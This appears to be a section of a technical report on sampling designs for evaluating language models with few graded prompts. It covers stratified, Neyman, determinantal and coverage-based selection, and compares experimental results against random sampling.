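A random sample can also be diverse. A sampling procedure can give every prompt a known inclusion probability while making some pairs of prompts unlikely to appear together. Whether this makes the estimate more precise depends on which pairs those are.

### The variance as a sum over pairs

Besides its own inclusion probability $\pi_i$, each prompt has a joint inclusion probability $\pi_{ij}$ with every other prompt $j$, the chance that the sample contains both. If separate coin tosses decided on the two prompts, $\pi_{ij}$ would equal $\pi_i\pi_j$. When it is lower, the procedure keeps the pair apart, which Tillé and Wilhelm (2016), in *Probability Sampling Designs*, call repulsion. For any procedure with a fixed sample size, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate has variance

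$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R) = \frac{1}{2N^2}\sum_{i\neq j}(\pi_i\pi_j-\pi_{ij})\left(\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}-\frac{y_j}{\pi_j}\right)^2 .$$

This is the Sen–Yates–Grundy formula, from 1953. It multiplies the repulsion between two prompts by the squared difference between their weighted labels. If every prompt has the same inclusion probability, $n/N$, the difference is zero for two failures or two passes, and only mixed pairs remain:

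$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i\text{ fails},\; j\text{ passes}}\left(\frac{n^2}{N^2}-\pi_{ij}\right).$$

The variance is therefore low if the procedure keeps apart prompts with the same outcome and often draws a failure together with a pass. The evaluator doesn't know the outcomes in advance, so they have to rely on similarity. Keeping similar prompts apart lowers the variance if they have similar outcomes, but raises it if near-identical prompts have opposite ones.

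A pool contains four prompts: A and its rewording A′, and B and its rewording B′. Two of the four fail, and the evaluator can grade only two. With a simple random sample, the estimated failure rate has a variance of 0.083 whichever two fail. The evaluator could instead draw one prompt at random from each pair. If A and A′ are the failures, every such sample contains one failure and one pass, so the estimate is always right and its variance is zero. If A and B are the failures, the sample can contain two failures or none, and the variance rises to 0.125.

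The total repulsion between prompt $i$ and the rest of the pool is also limited. Every sample that contains $i$ contains $n-1$ other prompts, so this total is $\pi_i(1-\pi_i)$ under any fixed-size procedure, including simple random sampling. A procedure can only move repulsion from some pairs to others. With 200 prompts drawn from 10,000, the total for each prompt is $0.02\times0.98=0.0196$. Never drawing a particular pair together uses $0.02^2=0.0004$, or about 2% of that total.

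Avoiding duplicates therefore improves precision only slightly. If the pool consisted of 5,000 pairs of equivalent prompts, never drawing both members of a pair would lower the variance by about 2%. To use all of the repulsion, a procedure has to avoid drawing each prompt together with 49 others that have similar outcomes.

### Stratified sampling

The simplest way to do this is to divide the pool into groups, called strata, and draw a separate random sample from each. All the repulsion is then between members of the same stratum. Let stratum $h$ contain a share $W_h$ of the pool and have failure rate $p_h$, and let the evaluator grade $n_h$ of its prompts, of which a share $\hat p_h$ fail. If each sample is small relative to its stratum, the estimate and its variance are

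$$\hat R=\sum_h W_h\hat p_h,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat R)\approx\sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}.$$

Proportional allocation gives each stratum a number of prompts proportional to its size, $n_h=nW_h$, and the variance of the estimate becomes $\frac1n\sum_h W_hp_h(1-p_h)$. The variance under simple random sampling, $p(1-p)/n$, equals this plus $\frac1n\sum_h W_h(p_h-p)^2$, which comes from differences in failure rate between strata. Proportional allocation removes the second term because the sample can no longer contain too many prompts from one stratum by chance.

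Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 that the variance is lowest when $n_h$ is proportional to $W_h\sigma_h$, where $\sigma_h=\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$ is the standard deviation of the labels in stratum $h$. The variance is then $\frac1n\big(\sum_h W_h\sigma_h\big)^2$. If this allocation exceeds the number of prompts in a stratum, the evaluator grades the entire stratum and recalculates the allocation for the others.

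Suppose a model fails on 15% of the prompts in a risky group that makes up 10% of the pool, and on 0.5% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is 1.95%. The table compares three ways to choose 200 test prompts from this pool, ignoring the finite-pool correction.

| Method | Prompts from the risky group | Expected failures | Standard error (percentage points) | Variance relative to random sampling |
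|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | about 20 | 3.9 | 0.98 | 100% |
| Proportional allocation | 20 | 3.9 | 0.93 | 90% |
| Neyman allocation | 72 | 11.4 | 0.70 | 51% |

Proportional allocation cuts the variance by about 10%. Neyman allocation cuts it by about 49%, as much as grading 189 more random prompts would. Four-fifths of that reduction comes from sampling the risky group more heavily, and the rest from representing both groups in fixed proportions. The square-root rule for LURE, which has no quotas, would cut the variance by 47% in this pool. If an evaluator can predict which prompts are risky, adding quotas reduces the variance only slightly more.

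Neyman allocation can make the estimate less precise than random sampling if the prediction is wrong. If both groups failed at the same rate, grading 72 prompts from the small group and 128 from the large one would give 29% more variance than random sampling. The estimate would still be unbiased, as it is under any allocation that gives every stratum at least one label. Proportional allocation carries almost no risk of increasing the variance.

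Liu and colleagues use a cautious version of Neyman's rule. They put questions on which the surrogate always gives the same answer into one stratum and divide the rest into four strata by entropy. Nobody knows $\sigma_h$ before grading, so they estimate it from how often the surrogate's ten answers agree, then add 0.75. The standard deviation of a 0-or-1 label is at most 0.5, so the constant outweighs the estimate, and no prompt can be more than 1.67 times as likely to be drawn as another. In the example pool, adding 0.75 to the true standard deviations would mean drawing 26 prompts from the risky group and would cut the variance by about 25%. The constant gives up half of the possible gain to protect against a poor surrogate.

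Using more strata also involves a trade-off, because it spreads the sample out more but can make the standard error harder to estimate. With 200 strata of 50 prompts and one label in each, the evaluator spreads the sample as much as stratification allows. But two prompts from the same stratum can't both be selected, and Tillé and Wilhelm note that the usual variance estimators are unbiased only if every pair has some chance of selection. The evaluator also can't tell from one label how much outcomes vary within a stratum. With two labels in each of 100 strata, the evaluator can estimate the standard error from the sample.

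### Spreading without fixed groups

Often a pool has no natural groups, only a measure of distance between prompts. Environmental statisticians have the same problem when they choose which forest plots to survey, because neighbouring plots tend to be alike. Tillé and Wilhelm point out that their methods work with any variables that define a distance. For prompts, an evaluator could use embeddings, which are lists of numbers from a language model that place texts with similar meanings close together.

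One such method, the local pivotal method, makes neighbouring items compete for a place in the sample:

1. Give every prompt its intended inclusion probability, such as 0.02.
2. Pick a prompt and its nearest neighbour among those still undecided, and add their probabilities to get 0.04.
3. Toss a coin, weighted by their current probabilities. The winner takes the full 0.04, and the loser drops to zero and is out.
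4. Repeat. When a combined probability reaches 1 or more, one of the two prompts enters the sample and the other keeps whatever is left over.

Each step leaves every prompt's probability unchanged on average, so each prompt keeps its intended chance of being included in the final sample. The probabilities of roughly 50 neighbouring prompts combine to produce one selection. *Intelligent n-Means Spatial Sampling* (2025) describes several alternatives. Spatially correlated Poisson sampling makes selections depend on one another so that close neighbours rarely enter the sample together. Another method orders the items along a line so that neighbours are near one another, then selects items at regular intervals.

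Tillé and Wilhelm compared such methods on a grid of 1,600 points, drawing 1,000 samples of 50 with each. They assigned every grid point to its nearest sampled point and measured how unequal the resulting areas were, so a lower score means a more even spread. The average score was 0.31 for simple random sampling, 0.10 for stratified sampling with 25 strata and 0.06 for the local pivotal method. The score measures only how evenly the samples covered the grid, not the error of any estimate.

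Outcomes are rarely identical even among close neighbours, so Tillé and Wilhelm also give the expected variance for correlated outcomes. Repulsion between two prompts reduces this variance in proportion to the covariance between their outcomes. The surrogate's covariance matrix played the same role in the Gaussian criteria, but here an error in the covariances can't bias the estimate.

### Determinantal point processes

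The drawback of most spreading methods is that the joint inclusion probabilities are hard to calculate, so the evaluator has to approximate the standard error. A determinantal point process (DPP) avoids this. Loonis and Mary (2015), in *Determinantal sampling designs*, define it by a symmetric matrix $M$ with one row and column per prompt and eigenvalues between 0 and 1. The probability that the sample contains every prompt in a set is the determinant of that set's part of $M$. For one prompt and for two, this gives

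$$\pi_i=M_{ii},\qquad \pi_{ij}=M_{ii}M_{jj}-M_{ij}^2 .$$

The diagonal entries of $M$ set each prompt's inclusion probability, and the other entries set how strongly pairs of prompts repel each other. If two prompts each have an inclusion probability of 0.02 and $M_{ij}=0.01$, they appear together with probability 0.0003, compared with 0.0004 if they were drawn independently. If $M_{ij}=0.02$, they never appear together.

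The sample size is fixed only if every eigenvalue of $M$ is 0 or 1. In that case, each prompt has a vector $v_i$ of $n$ numbers whose squared length is $\pi_i$, and $M_{ij}$ is the inner product of $v_i$ and $v_j$. To draw a sample, the evaluator picks a prompt with probability proportional to the squared length of its vector, removes the part of every other vector that lies along the chosen one, and repeats with the shortened vectors until there are $n$ prompts. A prompt whose vector points the same way as one already drawn cannot be chosen, because its vector has been shortened to zero.

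The inclusion probabilities can take any values that add up to a whole number. An evaluator can therefore oversample a risky group, as in Neyman allocation, and spread out the sample within it. Loonis and Mary give an explicit matrix for this, which depends on the order of the list. If the probabilities are equal and the budget divides the pool evenly, the method reduces to stratified sampling with one random item from each consecutive block of the list.

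They tested their matrix on 5,891 geographical areas of France, estimating totals such as pensions and unemployment benefits from samples of 30 to 600 areas. The matrix gave less variable estimates than two methods that official statisticians commonly use. However, they had sorted the areas by the quantity they were estimating. To do the same, an evaluator would have to sort the prompts by their labels, so the test indicates only what a DPP can do with perfect information.

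Tremblay, Barthelmé and Amblard (2018) prove in *Determinantal Point Processes for Coresets* that an estimate from a fixed-size DPP never has a higher variance than one from the same number of independent draws with replacement, if the inclusion probabilities match. When every prompt is equally likely to be included, the variance is therefore at most $p(1-p)/n$. For 200 prompts from a pool of 10,000, this limit is only 2% above the variance of simple random sampling, so even a useless similarity measure would barely reduce precision. In the pool of four prompts, the variance was 50% higher than under simple random sampling, but only because the sample was half the pool.

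Software can cause a subtler problem. It often starts from a similarity matrix, makes each set's probability proportional to the determinant of the corresponding submatrix, and forces the sample to have exactly $n$ items. Tremblay and colleagues warn that the inclusion probabilities then generally differ from the diagonal of $M$. These probabilities can also vary greatly between prompts. If the evaluator draws two prompts this way from a pool of 90 identical prompts and 10 unrelated ones, each unrelated prompt has a 10.5% chance of selection and each copy about 1.1%. An unweighted average would give the unrelated prompts about half the influence, although they make up a tenth of the pool.

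Repulsion between sample points can make the error fall faster as the sample grows. *Monte Carlo with Determinantal Point Processes* (Bardenet and Hardy, 2016) shows this for numerical integration, where the aim is to estimate a function's average over a region from its values at $n$ points. Independent random points give a mean squared error that falls in proportion to $1/n$. Points from the paper's DPP, weighted by inclusion probability, give an unbiased estimate whose mean squared error falls in proportion to $1/n^{1+1/d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. Simulations in one to four dimensions agreed with this rate.

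The extra factor is $n^{-1/d}$. At $n=200$, ignoring constants, it is 0.005 in one dimension, 0.07 in two, 0.59 in ten and 0.95 in a hundred. Embeddings typically have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, although the prompts in a real pool may vary along far fewer. The result also requires a smooth function, but a small change in wording can turn a pass into a failure. Spreading prompts along one or two well-chosen variables, such as the surrogate's predicted failure rate, looks more promising than spreading them over a full embedding.

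### The most diverse set, and sets that cover the pool

A DPP draws a set at random, with diverse sets more likely. An evaluator could instead search for the single set with the largest determinant, as Ober and colleagues do when they choose a batch. Reweighting can't remove the bias of this deterministic choice. The set may also represent the pool poorly, as when BatchBALD chose ten unrelated prompts ahead of 90 variants of one attack.

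Coverage objectives take the rest of the pool into account. They look for a set $A$ such that every prompt in the pool is close to a chosen one. Facility location, named after the problem of placing warehouses near customers, maximises

$$f(A)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j\in A}w_{ij},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the similarity between prompts $i$ and $j$. Each prompt counts through its most similar chosen prompt, so the objective rewards good coverage on average. The k-center objective minimises the worst case, the distance from the most isolated prompt to its nearest chosen one:

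$$\min_{A}\;\max_{i}\;\min_{j\in A}\,d(i,j).$$

Sener and Savarese, in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), brought k-center into batch active learning. Finding the best set is too slow for large pools, so they repeatedly added the point farthest from everything chosen so far. If the distances obey the triangle inequality, the largest distance from any point in the pool to its nearest chosen point is at most twice the smallest possible.

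The two objectives can lead to very different estimates. Suppose 100 prompts lie along a line, with 80 at position 0, 19 at position 1 and one at position 10. The 19 prompts at position 1 fail and the rest pass, so the failure rate is 19%. The evaluator grades two prompts, then gives each of the 100 prompts the label of the nearest graded one.

| Objective | Positions chosen | Estimated failure rate |
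|---|---|---|
| Facility location (similarity falls steadily with distance) | 0 and 1 | 20% |
| k-center | 0 and 10 | 0% |
| k-center, equally good choice | 1 and 10 | 99% |

k-center has to spend a label on the isolated prompt, and is then indifferent between the two large groups. Equilbey (2026), in *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?*, found the same tendency on 2,000 images of handwritten digits, where k-center left the average image farther from its nearest labelled neighbour than random sampling did. Minimising the average distance gave more accurate classifiers than random sampling on the image data, though not on a simulated data set with overlapping classes. Those experiments measured training, not the estimation of a rate.

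Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Coresets Before Score Sets*, apply facility location to test prompts from capability benchmarks. They embed each prompt together with its reference answer and measure similarity by the cosine between embeddings, setting negative values to zero. Facility location has diminishing returns, so building the set one prompt at a time has the same 63% guarantee as BatchBALD. But almost any prompt is slightly similar to most of the pool, so the first few choices captured nearly all of the attainable score, and later candidates were hard to tell apart. They therefore keep only the highest similarities for each prompt. To choose how many to keep, they use results from models that had already been run on the full benchmarks, which an evaluator with a new pool may not have.

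They estimate each benchmark's score as the plain average of its chosen prompts, so a prompt that represents five others counts as much as one that represents 500. Weighting each label by the number of prompts it represents, as in the table, avoids that distortion. The weighted estimate can still be biased, and it comes with no standard error.

### What the similarity measure has to get right

The formal requirements are mild. A DPP needs a matrix with no negative eigenvalues, facility location needs nonnegative similarities for its guarantee, and the k-center shortcut needs distances that obey the triangle inequality. Cosine similarities with the negative values set to zero meet the requirement for facility location but can fail the one for a DPP.

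Spreading the sample out helps only when prompts that are close under the similarity measure tend to have the same outcome on the model under test. For a covering set, the error can't exceed the share of prompts in the pool whose label differs from that of their nearest graded prompt. This follows from comparing each prompt's label with its neighbour's, and Equilbey uses the same argument to bound the loss of a trained classifier. But when failures are rare, a small share of mismatches doesn't guarantee a useful estimate. If 2% of the pool fails and all 200 graded prompts pass, the estimate is zero even though 98% of the prompts match their nearest graded prompt.

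Distance alone can't guarantee a match. Sener and Savarese justified k-center with a bound that assumes outcome probabilities change gradually with distance. Equilbey shows that, when each item has a definite label, such a bound is informative only if the largest distance from any item to its nearest selected item is smaller than the gap between the closest two items with different labels. On the 2,000 images of digits, k-center met this condition only after 88% to 93% of the pool was labeled, depending on the distance measure. In a pool of prompts, a single pair of near-identical attacks with opposite outcomes would make the gap almost zero.

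Some evidence suggests that embeddings help predict outcomes. In *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) predicted whether a model's answer was correct from existing uncertainty scores and the model's results on the most similar earlier questions. Their predictions were consistently better than the uncertainty scores alone. However, they were predicting correct answers, and a prompt's topic may be a better guide to whether a model knows the answer than to whether an attack will work.

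An evaluator who has labels from an earlier model can check a similarity measure before relying on it. The evaluator groups the pool by similarity, takes the failing prompts, and finds the share $q$ of their group-mates that also fail. With proportional allocation across those groups, the variance is lower than under random sampling by a fraction $(q-p)/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the overall failure rate. In the pool with failure rates of 0.5% and 15%, $q$ is 11.7%, six times the overall rate, but the variance falls by only 10%. To halve the variance by spreading alone, about 51% of a failing prompt's group-mates would also have to fail.

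## Do selected prompts beat random ones in experiments?

Selected prompts beat random ones in some experiments and lose to them in others. In the more successful tests on language models, selection lowered the squared error by about a quarter to a third compared with a random sample of the same size. It failed most often when the model under test was stronger than the models that guided the selection.

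The experiments also differ in what they estimate. An evaluator with one new model wants that model's failure rate. A developer comparing many models may want one small set of prompts that reproduces all their scores, or one that only ranks the models correctly. Almost all of this evidence comes from capability benchmarks, where a failure is a wrong answer rather than an unsafe response.

### Active testing of one model

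Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, estimated the average loss of Llama 2 and Gemma 3 models on five classification tasks. In four, the models sorted sentences, for example by whether they contained hate speech. The fifth was MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The loss was log loss, which is the same as the cross-entropy in the earlier image experiments.

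Earlier versions of active testing retrained the surrogate as labels came in, which is too slow for large language models. Berrada and colleagues put up to 50 labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt and never updated it. They sampled items in proportion to the surrogate's predicted loss for the target model, kept every probability above a tenth of the uniform probability, and corrected the average with LURE. On the four sentence tasks, with budgets of up to 400 labels, the squared error was typically 32% lower than under random sampling.

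The gains were larger for weak models than for strong ones. For Llama 2 7B with labelled examples in its prompt, all three surrogates beat random sampling on all five tasks at 200 labels. The table gives the results for Llama 2 70B with labelled examples, the most accurate model in the study. Each entry is the median squared error divided by that of random sampling, so a value above 1 means selection did worse.

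| Task | 7B surrogate | 70B surrogate | Gemma 3 4B surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.84 | 2.26 | 1.00 |
| Subjective or objective | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Hate speech | 1.18 | 1.05 | 0.93 |
| MMLU | 1.31 | 1.12 | 0.93 |

Selection did worse than random sampling in six of the 15 cases. The 7B surrogate didn't help with subjective sentences because the losses it predicted were almost uncorrelated with the actual ones (about −0.03). On MMLU it answered only 42% of the questions correctly, so it predicted the mistakes of a model that answered 65% correctly poorly. Gemma 3 4B did better than the 7B surrogate on most tasks despite being smaller. Berrada and colleagues suggest that taking the surrogate from a different family of models helps.

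The 70B surrogate failed on film reviews because of labelling errors in the data. When a review had the wrong label, the target model and the surrogate both gave the true label a high probability. The surrogate therefore predicted almost no loss and gave the review a low chance of selection, but the loss measured against the wrong label was very large. By 400 labels, the squared error was 3.4 times that of random sampling. Berrada and colleagues then removed the 136 reviews with a loss above 3, about two-thirds of which had wrong labels, and the problem disappeared. The 7B surrogate made less confident predictions and did not have this problem.

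Safety graders make mistakes too, and a large LURE weight would magnify a harmless response that a grader had wrongly marked as a failure.

An evaluator runs a test only once and needs to estimate how accurate the result is. Berrada and colleagues estimate the variance with a bootstrap, redrawing the weighted losses with replacement 1,000 times and measuring how much the average changes. Their nominal 95% intervals contained the true mean squared error 88% of the time overall, and about 94% of the time in most runs with at least 100 labels. But a bootstrap only reuses losses already in the sample, so it can't detect a type of failure that the surrogate missed if the sample contains no examples of it.

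### Stratifying by a surrogate's uncertainty

Liu and colleagues tried to extend this approach to models that write out their answers. They used four academic and visual benchmarks, with pools of 198 to 12,032 questions. A program extracted the final answer from each written response. In each test, a smaller or weaker model served as the surrogate for a stronger one from the same series, such as GPT-5.4 Nano for GPT-5.4.

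Liu and colleagues first kept LURE and replaced the probability of a single label with the surrogate's average uncertainty over all the words it generated. At 100 labels, this did not beat random sampling on any of the four benchmarks. Uncertainty about words is a poor measure of uncertainty about answers, because a model can split its probability between "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", which give the same answer. Language models are also overconfident, so most of the scores fell in a narrow range and barely distinguished easy questions from hard ones. They then used semantic entropy, which measures disagreement between the meanings of the surrogate's answers, but LURE still did not beat random sampling.

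Their own method drops LURE and uses the five entropy strata and the cautious allocation described earlier. If stratum $h$ has $N_h$ questions, and $p_h$ is the average share of the surrogate's ten answers that match its most common one, the number of labels for the stratum is

$$m_h \propto N_h\left(\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)} + 0.75\right),$$

with at least one label in each.

The method changes the allocation only slightly. Suppose the surrogate always agrees with itself on 1,800 of 3,000 questions, and the other 1,200 fall into four equal strata with average agreement of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. With 100 labels, proportional allocation gives 60 to the first group and 10 to each of the others. Liu and colleagues' formula gives 49 to the first group and between 11 and 14 to each of the others.

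This was enough to reduce the mean squared error by up to 28% at 70 labels. The savings in labels were similar:

| Benchmark | Surrogate and target | Random labels | Labels with the new method | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | Qwen-3.5 4B and 9B | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen-3.5 2B and 4B | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | GPT-5.4 Nano and GPT-5.4 | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench | Qwen-3-VL 2B and 4B | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

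The average saving was 22.9%. A closer test on MMLU-Redux, with the 2B surrogate and the 9B target, separated the effect of the strata from that of the allocation. Averaged over five budgets, the error was 91.4% of that of random sampling with proportional allocation across the strata, and 83.7% with the new method. Neyman allocation with the true standard deviations, which an evaluator could not know, reduced it only to 82.8%, so knowing exactly how much the labels vary in each stratum would have helped very little more.

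Small differences in these results are mostly noise. At 100 labels, the new method had 80.7% of the error of random sampling, while allocation with the true standard deviations had 85.7%, even though that allocation is the best possible in theory. With 3,000 simulated samples, each mean squared error has a standard error of about 2.6% of its value, so two methods can easily differ by three points by chance.

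### Why LURE worked in one study and not in the other

Unlike the other group, Berrada and colleagues averaged log loss. A surrogate's entropy equals the expected log loss if its predictions are right, so drawing items in proportion to entropy is a reasonable way to estimate log loss. This worked well when they tried it with the 7B surrogate and the 70B target, without using the target's predictions.

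Entropy is a much worse guide when each answer is either right or wrong. A surrogate that gives the same answer ten times has an entropy of zero, whether the answer is right or wrong. If it is wrong, the stronger model may well get the question wrong too, but LURE with entropy-based probabilities would almost never draw that question, and would give it a very large weight when it did. Even probabilities proportional to the true chance of failure would give no advantage over random sampling for 0-or-1 labels, as shown earlier.

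The groups also summarised their errors differently. Berrada and colleagues reported the median squared error, while Liu and colleagues reported the mean, which is far more sensitive to occasional large errors. In the earlier example where the surrogate missed half of the failures, LURE with some uniform sampling mixed in drew one of the missed failures in only about one run in ten. If it estimated everything else exactly, the other runs would give an estimate of 1%, so the median squared error would be about 1 squared percentage point, the same as for random sampling. But the runs that drew a missed failure would give about 10%, raising the mean squared error to around 9, almost five times the 1.9 for random sampling.

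Liu and colleagues blame LURE's reweighting, but their experiments do not separate its effect from that of the choice of probabilities. Their method keeps the probabilities so close together that no label can have a very large weight. LURE would also have been stable with probabilities that close together.

The stratified method is the safer choice for estimating one model's failure rate. Its gains are modest, but Liu and colleagues measured them on right-or-wrong answers and used a metric that includes the worst runs.

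### Diverse subsets and top scorers

Yao and colleagues compared greedy, diverse and random selection on a much larger scale. They chose between 70 and 200 prompts from a pool of 61,498, which combined 35 benchmarks, and used them to estimate the scores of 18 leading models. They measured the gap between the estimated and true scores as a percentage of the true score, so an overall error of 5% for a model with a true score of 60% is 3 percentage points. They also computed the error separately for five types of ability, such as coding and mathematics, before averaging, so that overestimates of one ability could not cancel underestimates of another.

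| Selection method | Overall error, 80 prompts | Overall error, 200 prompts | Error by ability, 80 prompts | Error by ability, 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.4% | 7.9% | 21.3% | 17.4% |
| Hardest prompts | 69.3% | 67.8% | 69.2% | 68.4% |
| Prompts that best track the overall score | 40.0% | 37.1% | 48.6% | 46.9% |
| k-center | 13.9% | 10.6% | 29.0% | 15.0% |
| One prompt from each cluster | 8.0% | 6.1% | 25.4% | 14.1% |
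| Largest determinant, centred embeddings | 7.7% | 7.5% | 26.6% | 15.9% |
| Largest determinant, cosine similarity | 12.9% | 11.8% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Facility location | 5.0% | 5.3% | 14.1% | 11.3% |

Greedy selection, which picks the hardest prompts, was by far the worst. Every model scores low on those prompts, and the estimate is a plain average that doesn't correct for this. Choosing the prompts whose results best tracked the models' overall scores also worked poorly. Yao and colleagues found that both rules tended to take most of their prompts from a single benchmark.

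Of the methods in these experiments, the determinant methods are the closest to BatchBALD. Yao and colleagues call them determinantal point processes, but the methods did not draw sets at random. They built one set step by step, as BatchBALD does for a Gaussian surrogate, using text similarities in place of predicted covariances. At 80 prompts, all six versions had a larger error by ability than random selection. At 200 prompts, only one had a smaller error. That version differed from the cosine version mainly in subtracting the average embedding first, which suggests the results depend heavily on how the evaluator measures similarity.

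Facility location had the lowest error in nearly every comparison, but the random baseline was probably weaker than it needed to be. The overall error of random selection fell by only 6% as the sample grew from 80 prompts to 200, whereas the typical error of an unbiased sample should fall by about 37%. A likely reason is that the overall score weights every benchmark equally, while a random sample from the combined pool takes most of its prompts from the largest benchmarks. One benchmark had 12,032 prompts, about a fifth of the pool. A benchmark with 60 prompts would be missing from about four in five random samples of 200, and the estimate leaves out any benchmark with no chosen prompts.

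Drawing the same number of random prompts from each benchmark would avoid this. The main version of facility location had a similar advantage, because it treated prompts from different benchmarks as having nothing in common and so spread its choices across benchmarks. Yao and colleagues also ran facility location without that restriction, and it still beat random selection, so the advantage does not explain the whole gap. But this comparison doesn't show how much facility location would improve on a random sample stratified by benchmark. Facility location's overall error stayed at about 5% as the number of prompts grew from 80 to 200, as one would expect if much of the error were bias.

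### Coverage and information

In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola (2026) directly compared coverage with information, but for choosing whole benchmarks instead of prompts. Given the past scores of many models, the task was to pick a few benchmarks to run on a new model and predict its scores on the rest. A Gaussian model made the predictions using the correlations between benchmarks.

Two of the criteria measured information. Entropy maximises the log-determinant of the chosen benchmarks' correlation matrix, which is again BatchBALD without the noise term. Mutual information measures how much can be learned about the unchosen scores from the chosen ones. Two other criteria measured coverage. Explained variance adds up how much of each benchmark's variance the chosen set predicts, while facility location counts only the best single predictor of each benchmark in that set.

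The table shows the share of variance in the remaining scores that the predictions explained with five benchmarks. A negative value means that the predictions were worse than assuming every new model is average.

| Collection of scores | Facility location | Explained variance | Mutual information | Entropy | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 MMLU subjects, 5,452 models | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.906 | 0.913 | 0.890 |
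| 56 text-embedding tasks, 263 models | 0.767 | 0.790 | 0.767 | 0.746 | 0.744 |
| 114 benchmarks from nine leaderboards, 118 models | 0.614 | 0.593 | 0.465 | 0.503 | 0.563 |
| BenchPress: 49 benchmarks, 83 models | 0.053 | −0.085 | −0.059 | −0.300 | 0.120 |

In 32 comparisons across 11 collections, with up to three set sizes each, facility location was significantly better than entropy in 15 and significantly better than mutual information in 15. It was never significantly worse than either. An earlier version of the paper recommended mutual information because it beat entropy for small sets. That result depended on how the software's rounding error broke an exact tie for entropy's first choice, and the current version withdraws it.

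The information criteria failed for a similar reason to the one that led BatchBALD to choose the ten unrelated prompts ahead of 90 variants of one attack. Entropy adds the benchmark that those already chosen predict worst, which may be an outlier that predicts nothing else. Mutual information favours benchmarks that the others predict well, whether or not they predict the others. On the scores from nine leaderboards, mutual information usually chose the overall score of Arena-Hard-Auto, a test of chat ability, first. The other benchmarks appeared to predict 95% of the variance in that score, but it alone predicted only 17% of the variance in theirs, compared with 53% for astronomy, a single MMLU subject.

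An evaluator who wants one failure rate should still minimise the variance of the pool average, because the coverage criteria reward accurate predictions of each benchmark separately.

All the criteria also need reliable estimates of correlations. In BenchPress, only a third of the scores were available, and no method was significantly better than random choice for any number of benchmarks. Based on the estimated correlations, the set chosen by explained variance should have explained 76% of the remaining variance, but its predictions were worse than predicting the average score. A surrogate for unsafe behaviour, fitted to incomplete results from earlier models, could be wrong in the same way.

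Even with good data, the advantage over random choice shrank quickly as the number of benchmarks grew. On the text-embedding tasks, facility location explained 16 percentage points more of the variance than random choice with one benchmark, but only two points more with five, a difference that was not significant.

### Selectors fitted to older models

Many selection methods use earlier models' results to find questions that separated good models from bad ones, or groups of questions that the same models got right. Kawano and colleagues cite *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025), which tested such methods. None of the methods consistently beat the average score on a random subset when the model being evaluated was more accurate than the earlier models.

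*Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found much the same on a larger collection of 70 benchmarks, covering text, images and tasks for agents. The researchers gave each method the results of five models, kept between 2% and 50% of each benchmark, and estimated the scores of other models. The first three columns of the table show the average error in percentage points over all subset sizes. The last two show the error when they kept 20% of the questions and tested models chosen to be unlike the ones used for fitting.

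| Method | Text | Images and text | Agents | Fitted to weaker models, tested on stronger | Fitted to older models, tested on newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.47 | 3.24 | 6.14 | 2.02 | 2.01 |
| ZipBench | 3.23 | 3.19 | 6.01 | 2.43 | 2.15 |
| TinyBenchmarks | 3.65 | 3.40 | 6.27 | 2.46 | 2.27 |
| Anchor Points | 6.52 | 6.53 | 8.26 | 5.63 | 8.23 |
| SparseEval (neural network) | 11.87 | 13.67 | 11.74 | 16.43 | 11.71 |
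| BestRand | 2.92 | 2.87 | 5.43 | 1.74 | 1.73 |

TinyBenchmarks and ZipBench estimate each question's difficulty and take one question from each cluster of similar ones. They were about as accurate as random sampling on familiar kinds of model, and less accurate on stronger or newer models. SparseEval trains a network to predict the full score from a few answers, and it was far less accurate on both groups of models.

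Five models are very few to learn from, and the learned methods improved when Ling and colleagues gave them more. With hundreds or thousands of earlier models, the best of these methods roughly matched BestRand. A safety team is more likely to be in a position like the five-model case. It may have comparable results on its own prompts from only a handful of models, and the model it most needs to test is usually newer and stronger than all of them.

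### Choosing among random draws

BestRand, Ling and colleagues' own method, also uses results from earlier models, but only to reject unlucky random samples. To choose $k$ questions, it takes these steps:

1. Draw a random pool of $4k$ questions and run five older models, called probes, on all of them.
2. Record each probe's average score on that pool.
3. Draw 128 random sets of $k$ questions from the pool.
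4. Keep the set on which the five probes' averages are closest to their averages on the pool, and run the new models on that set alone.

On text benchmarks, the average errors in the table are about 16% lower than with random sampling. Grading about 40% more random questions would reduce the error by the same amount, because the error of a random sample is inversely proportional to the square root of its size.

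The method resembles stratified sampling in surveys. With a single probe and 0-or-1 labels, keeping only sets with the right share of probe failures is the same as proportional stratification by whether the probe failed. How well it works depends on how well the probe's failures predict the new model's. Suppose two models each fail on 2% of a pool, and half of the prompts that one fails on also make the other fail. Their labels then have a correlation of 0.49, and matching the probe's failure rate on the whole pool would lower the variance of the estimate by 24%. Matching its failure rate on a random pool four times the size of the sample would lower the variance by about 18%, because the smaller pool has its own sampling error.

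To choose a final set of 200 prompts, BestRand also needs graded responses from five older models on 800 prompts, or 4,000 responses in all. If an expert has to grade them, it would be far better to have the expert grade more of the new model's responses instead. BestRand makes sense when the older results already exist, or when the evaluator will use the same 200 prompts on a long series of models.

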